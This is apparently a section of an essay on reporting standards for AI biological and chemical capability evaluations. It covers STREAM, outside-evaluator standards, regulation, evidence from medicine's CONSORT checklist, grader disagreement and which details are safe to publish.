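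## Do the checklists change what developers publish?

There is little evidence so far that the checklists have changed what developers publish. No developer seems to have cited STREAM in a model report, though a citation in a long system card would be easy to miss. The clearest use of Wei and colleagues' checklist is in STREAM. The lack of citations is weak evidence that developers ignore the checklists, because a developer could follow either one without naming it.

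A better test would compare reports from before and after August 2025, when STREAM came out. Reed and colleagues graded only earlier reports and recommended further rounds with newer models. Higher grades in a later round wouldn't be enough to show that STREAM caused the improvement, because Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were already becoming more detailed. The evidence would be stronger if developers had improved on items that STREAM includes, such as sample questions, but not on similar items it leaves out, such as the number of participants excluded.

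*Evaluation Cards* proposes a system that could help with this by filling in a standard report for each model from public sources and continuing to monitor what is missing. The system can find empty fields across thousands of models, but it would struggle to judge whether the filled ones are informative.

### What outside evaluators have adopted

Organisations that test other companies' models have moved faster than developers. Some of them formed the AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch event included speakers from METR, RAND and SecureBio. The forum's standard, AEF-1, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR staff contributed to both AEF-1 and STREAM. SecureBio, where two of STREAM's authors work, also helped write both. Support from METR and SecureBio therefore doesn't show that the idea has persuaded anyone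 new.

SecureBio describes how it applies AEF-1. It tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release. It also requests a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards. In its reports, it discloses which versions it had and for how long, and whether this access was enough to judge the risk. It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, but never payment that depends on the results. Developers can read a report in advance and point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

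These rules cover evaluators that have too little access or too close a relationship with the developer. SecureBio's account of them doesn't mention the people whose scores serve as a baseline. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it tested in April 2026, describes the three scientists who questioned the model by hand, including their fields, their 36 combined years of laboratory experience and the roughly 22 hours they spent. But the report omits the number of experts whom the model outscored and how SecureBio found them. A model report that left out these details would get no credit on STREAM's criterion for participants.

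The same report places GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile of experts on World Class Biology, a test of very rare knowledge. This means that it beat all of them except one, who, according to a caption, answered only two questions. Setting that person aside is reasonable, because a score based on two answers can easily be very high or very low. But some of the experts the model beat may also have answered only a few questions, and readers can't tell how many.

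Other recent work also concentrates on the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing outside tests. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises what assessments increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and supporting software, the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks on the results. None of these items is specifically about human participants. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has a working group on making biological evaluation results comparable, which starts from the principle that a result describes a particular system tested under a particular procedure. A human score likewise describes a particular group given a particular amount of time.

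### The Canadian advice

The Canadian AI Safety Institute belongs to an international network of government institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice. The guidance, NAAIMES (2026), is for outside evaluators and covers topics such as benchmark choice, elicitation and record-keeping.

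The Canadian institute's companion piece on disclosure, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (from ISED, Canada's department for innovation and industry), recommends as much transparency as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should state the test's purpose and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The piece recommends more disclosure for systems that pose more risk. It doesn't mention human baselines, although most of its advice would suit them.

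The Canadian institute recommends a confidence interval that shows how well the model would do on other questions of the same kind. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly would have a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. STREAM is less demanding and gives credit for an interval based only on repeated runs of the same questions, which can be much narrower. For example, SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs of 322 questions. The 0.3 presumably describes variation between runs. If we treat the questions as a random sample, the 95% margin could be as large as 5.5 points.

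### What the law requires

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to tell the EU's AI Office how a model's scores compare with human baselines, where applicable. The code doesn't prescribe how many people to test or what to report about their recruitment, time or pay. The full report goes to the AI Office. Companies need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

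California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more public disclosure but less detail about baselines. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law has no specific requirement to report on human participants, so the developer of the invented trial could probably comply with a line such as "1.5-fold uplift", without describing the control group.

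According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. From January 2028, the law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. But compliance auditors can hold a developer only to rules that apply to it. A developer that wanted its reporting checked could write STREAM into its own safety policy, which would give auditors specific requirements to check.

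### Did CONSORT improve medical reports?

Medicine has much better evidence on whether a reporting checklist works. Turner and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of CONSORT for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. They found 50 evaluations, which covered 16,604 trials. On 25 of 27 measures of completeness, trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT appeared to do better than trials in other journals, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Four of the five concern individual items:

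| What the trial report described | How many times as often in endorsing journals (99% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| How researchers kept upcoming assignments secret | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) |
| How they chose the sample size | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) |
| How they generated the random assignments | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) |
| The scientific background | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) |

The fifth was a total score across items. The small ratio for scientific background isn't surprising, because most researchers explain why they ran a trial without being told to. A checklist can help more with details that people often leave out.

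The largest improvement was in describing how researchers kept assignments secret, but only 45% of trials in journals that endorse CONSORT did this adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. CONSORT may not account for the whole difference, because none of the evaluations was a randomised experiment and fewer than one in ten adjusted for other differences between the journals. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors or attract more careful researchers.

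Journals that endorse CONSORT may do anything from linking to it in their instructions for authors to having editors check a completed form, but in every case an editor can send a paper back. A developer writes, edits and publishes its own model report, so nobody can reject it for leaving out how participants were recruited. McCaslin and colleagues name the machine-learning reproducibility checklist as perhaps the most successful example in AI, but it spread through conferences, which can also reject papers. A purely voluntary checklist is therefore likely to affect model reports less than CONSORT has affected trial reports.

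In one respect, reporting should be easier to change in AI than in medicine. CONSORT had to change the habits of thousands of research teams, while a few companies publish most of the reports on frontier models. If two or three of them adopted STREAM's template, a large share of the important reports would change within months. Nobody can yet measure such an effect, because there is no group of endorsing developers to compare with the rest.

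### Ticking items without informing anyone

A developer could satisfy a checklist while telling readers very little. STREAM's specific questions make this harder, but some gaps remain. For example, criterion 1(ii) concerns the scores that would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For full credit, a developer normally has to give these scores and justify them. If it states that a test contributes little to its safety assessment, it only has to meet the minimum. This invented passage would therefore earn the full point:

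> "This test contributes little to our safety assessment. No score on it would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a capability of concern."

A developer could dismiss all its tests by copying the passage under every benchmark. The best defence against this is criterion 6(i), which requires the report to connect its conclusion about risk with the evidence. A reader would then notice that the developer had dismissed its tests but still reached a conclusion.

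Leaving out a whole test is harder to notice. None of the 28 criteria requires a developer to list every test it ran, so a developer can raise its average grade by dropping the test it documented worst. McCaslin and colleagues warn about selective reporting, such as publishing only the results of tests with safeguards switched on. A sentence like "We ran nine ChemBio tests on this model and report all nine" would help, and an outside evaluator could verify it.

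The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid standards can encourage gaming, and it prefers flexible templates. But a developer with nothing good to report can use that flexibility to be vague. Specific questions seem better for facts such as the number of participants, where there is little room for vagueness. Free text suits a study's limitations, because nobody can list them in advance.

### Disagreement between graders

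Although five people tested STREAM before its release, it still left room for judgment. Reed and colleagues had to settle disagreements among themselves, and they considered some subjectivity unavoidable.

Broader categories can produce larger disagreements. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of an index of AI companies, describes Google DeepMind's ChemBio results for Gemini 2.5 Pro as having "AI (& human) baselines", but Reed and colleagues found that the Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. The two groups may have read different documents or counted different things as a baseline. STREAM reduces this problem by limiting graders to one document and having them check exactly what it states about the people tested.

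If future studies publish how often their graders agreed, simple percentages could make the grading look more reliable than it was, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two graders each give no credit on 60% of criteria, half a point on 25% and a full point on 15%. If they assigned those grades at random, they would still agree about 45% of the time. Agreement of 80% would then give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.64, which means it is 64% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

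Such disagreement matters when people use the grades to rank companies. If two graders differ by half a point on three of 20 criteria, their totals can differ by 1.5 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two similar reports. Small differences in a ranking therefore mean little. A developer that checks its own draft against STREAM doesn't have this problem, since it can add any detail that a strict grader might find missing.

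### Time before a launch

McCaslin and colleagues expect many criteria to need only a few sentences each, but the total can still be long. There are 15 criteria for each multiple-choice test with a human baseline, plus five that the report can cover once for all tests. At three sentences of 20 words per criterion, a report on six such tests would need about 5,700 words to cover them all.

Most of that text can be written before the final week. Before the new model exists, the developer already knows how it recruited the experts, what it paid them and how much time they had. If it uses the same baseline for its next model, it can reuse the description. Only the model's scores, the elicitation and the conclusions have to be added late. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best, such as how they built the test.

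The objection is stronger for a developer that never recorded the details, because it would have to track down people and old files just before a release. The objection also has some force for minor tests. A developer short of time should first document the tests that could change its release decision. The French institute in the same international network gives similar advice on running evaluations. As UK AISI summarises it, evaluators should work out which decision the results will inform and which results would change it.

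### Details that could help an attacker

The potential for harm is a serious objection to publishing some ChemBio details, but it hardly applies to facts about participants. The best evidence comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into what developers can tell the public, what they should share only with trusted networks (such as governments and selected researchers), and what they should keep private.

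| Detail | STREAM | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' expertise | Public | Public |
| Human scores | Public | Public |
| A sample question, redacted if necessary | Public | Public, unless it is still hazardous |
| Threat model | Type of attacker, kind of misuse and capabilities of concern | Full version for trusted networks only |
| Elicitation | Public, or attestation for sensitive parts | Trusted networks, with a general description possibly public |
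| Detailed methods of an uplift study | No scored criterion | Trusted networks or private |

The two agree on almost everything a human baseline needs. The forum also wants public reports to describe participants' experience with the AI and any concerns about statistical power. A developer that doesn't say who its experts were can't easily justify the omission by citing the risk of misuse.

They are further apart on uplift studies. The forum would publish that a study was a controlled trial, but keep its detailed methods private or within trusted networks. This makes sense for the laboratory protocol, but much less for the size of the groups, the time limit or whether the control group had internet access, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from these. The forum doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of detail, so a cautious developer could withhold both.

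The Frontier Model Forum's tiers also leave less public evidence than STREAM's attestations do. A developer following the tiers can share the details with a trusted network or with nobody, and readers may never learn that those details exist. In separate guidance, the forum describes a stronger check, a "confirmatory" assessment, in which outsiders examine how a developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow.

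Outside evaluators sometimes need to keep information from the developer too, such as test questions that could end up in training data. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, so evaluators may be able to use a developer's model without revealing their questions.

The forum's tiers can also change with the result. Some experts it cites want more transparency when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check a claim that supports a release. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the risk level. Anthropic and OpenAI already treat their leading models as having crossed their lower ChemBio thresholds, so this exception could now cover many of the most important tests. It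 should not cover how many experts took part or how long they had, because those facts are no more dangerous to publish when the model does well.
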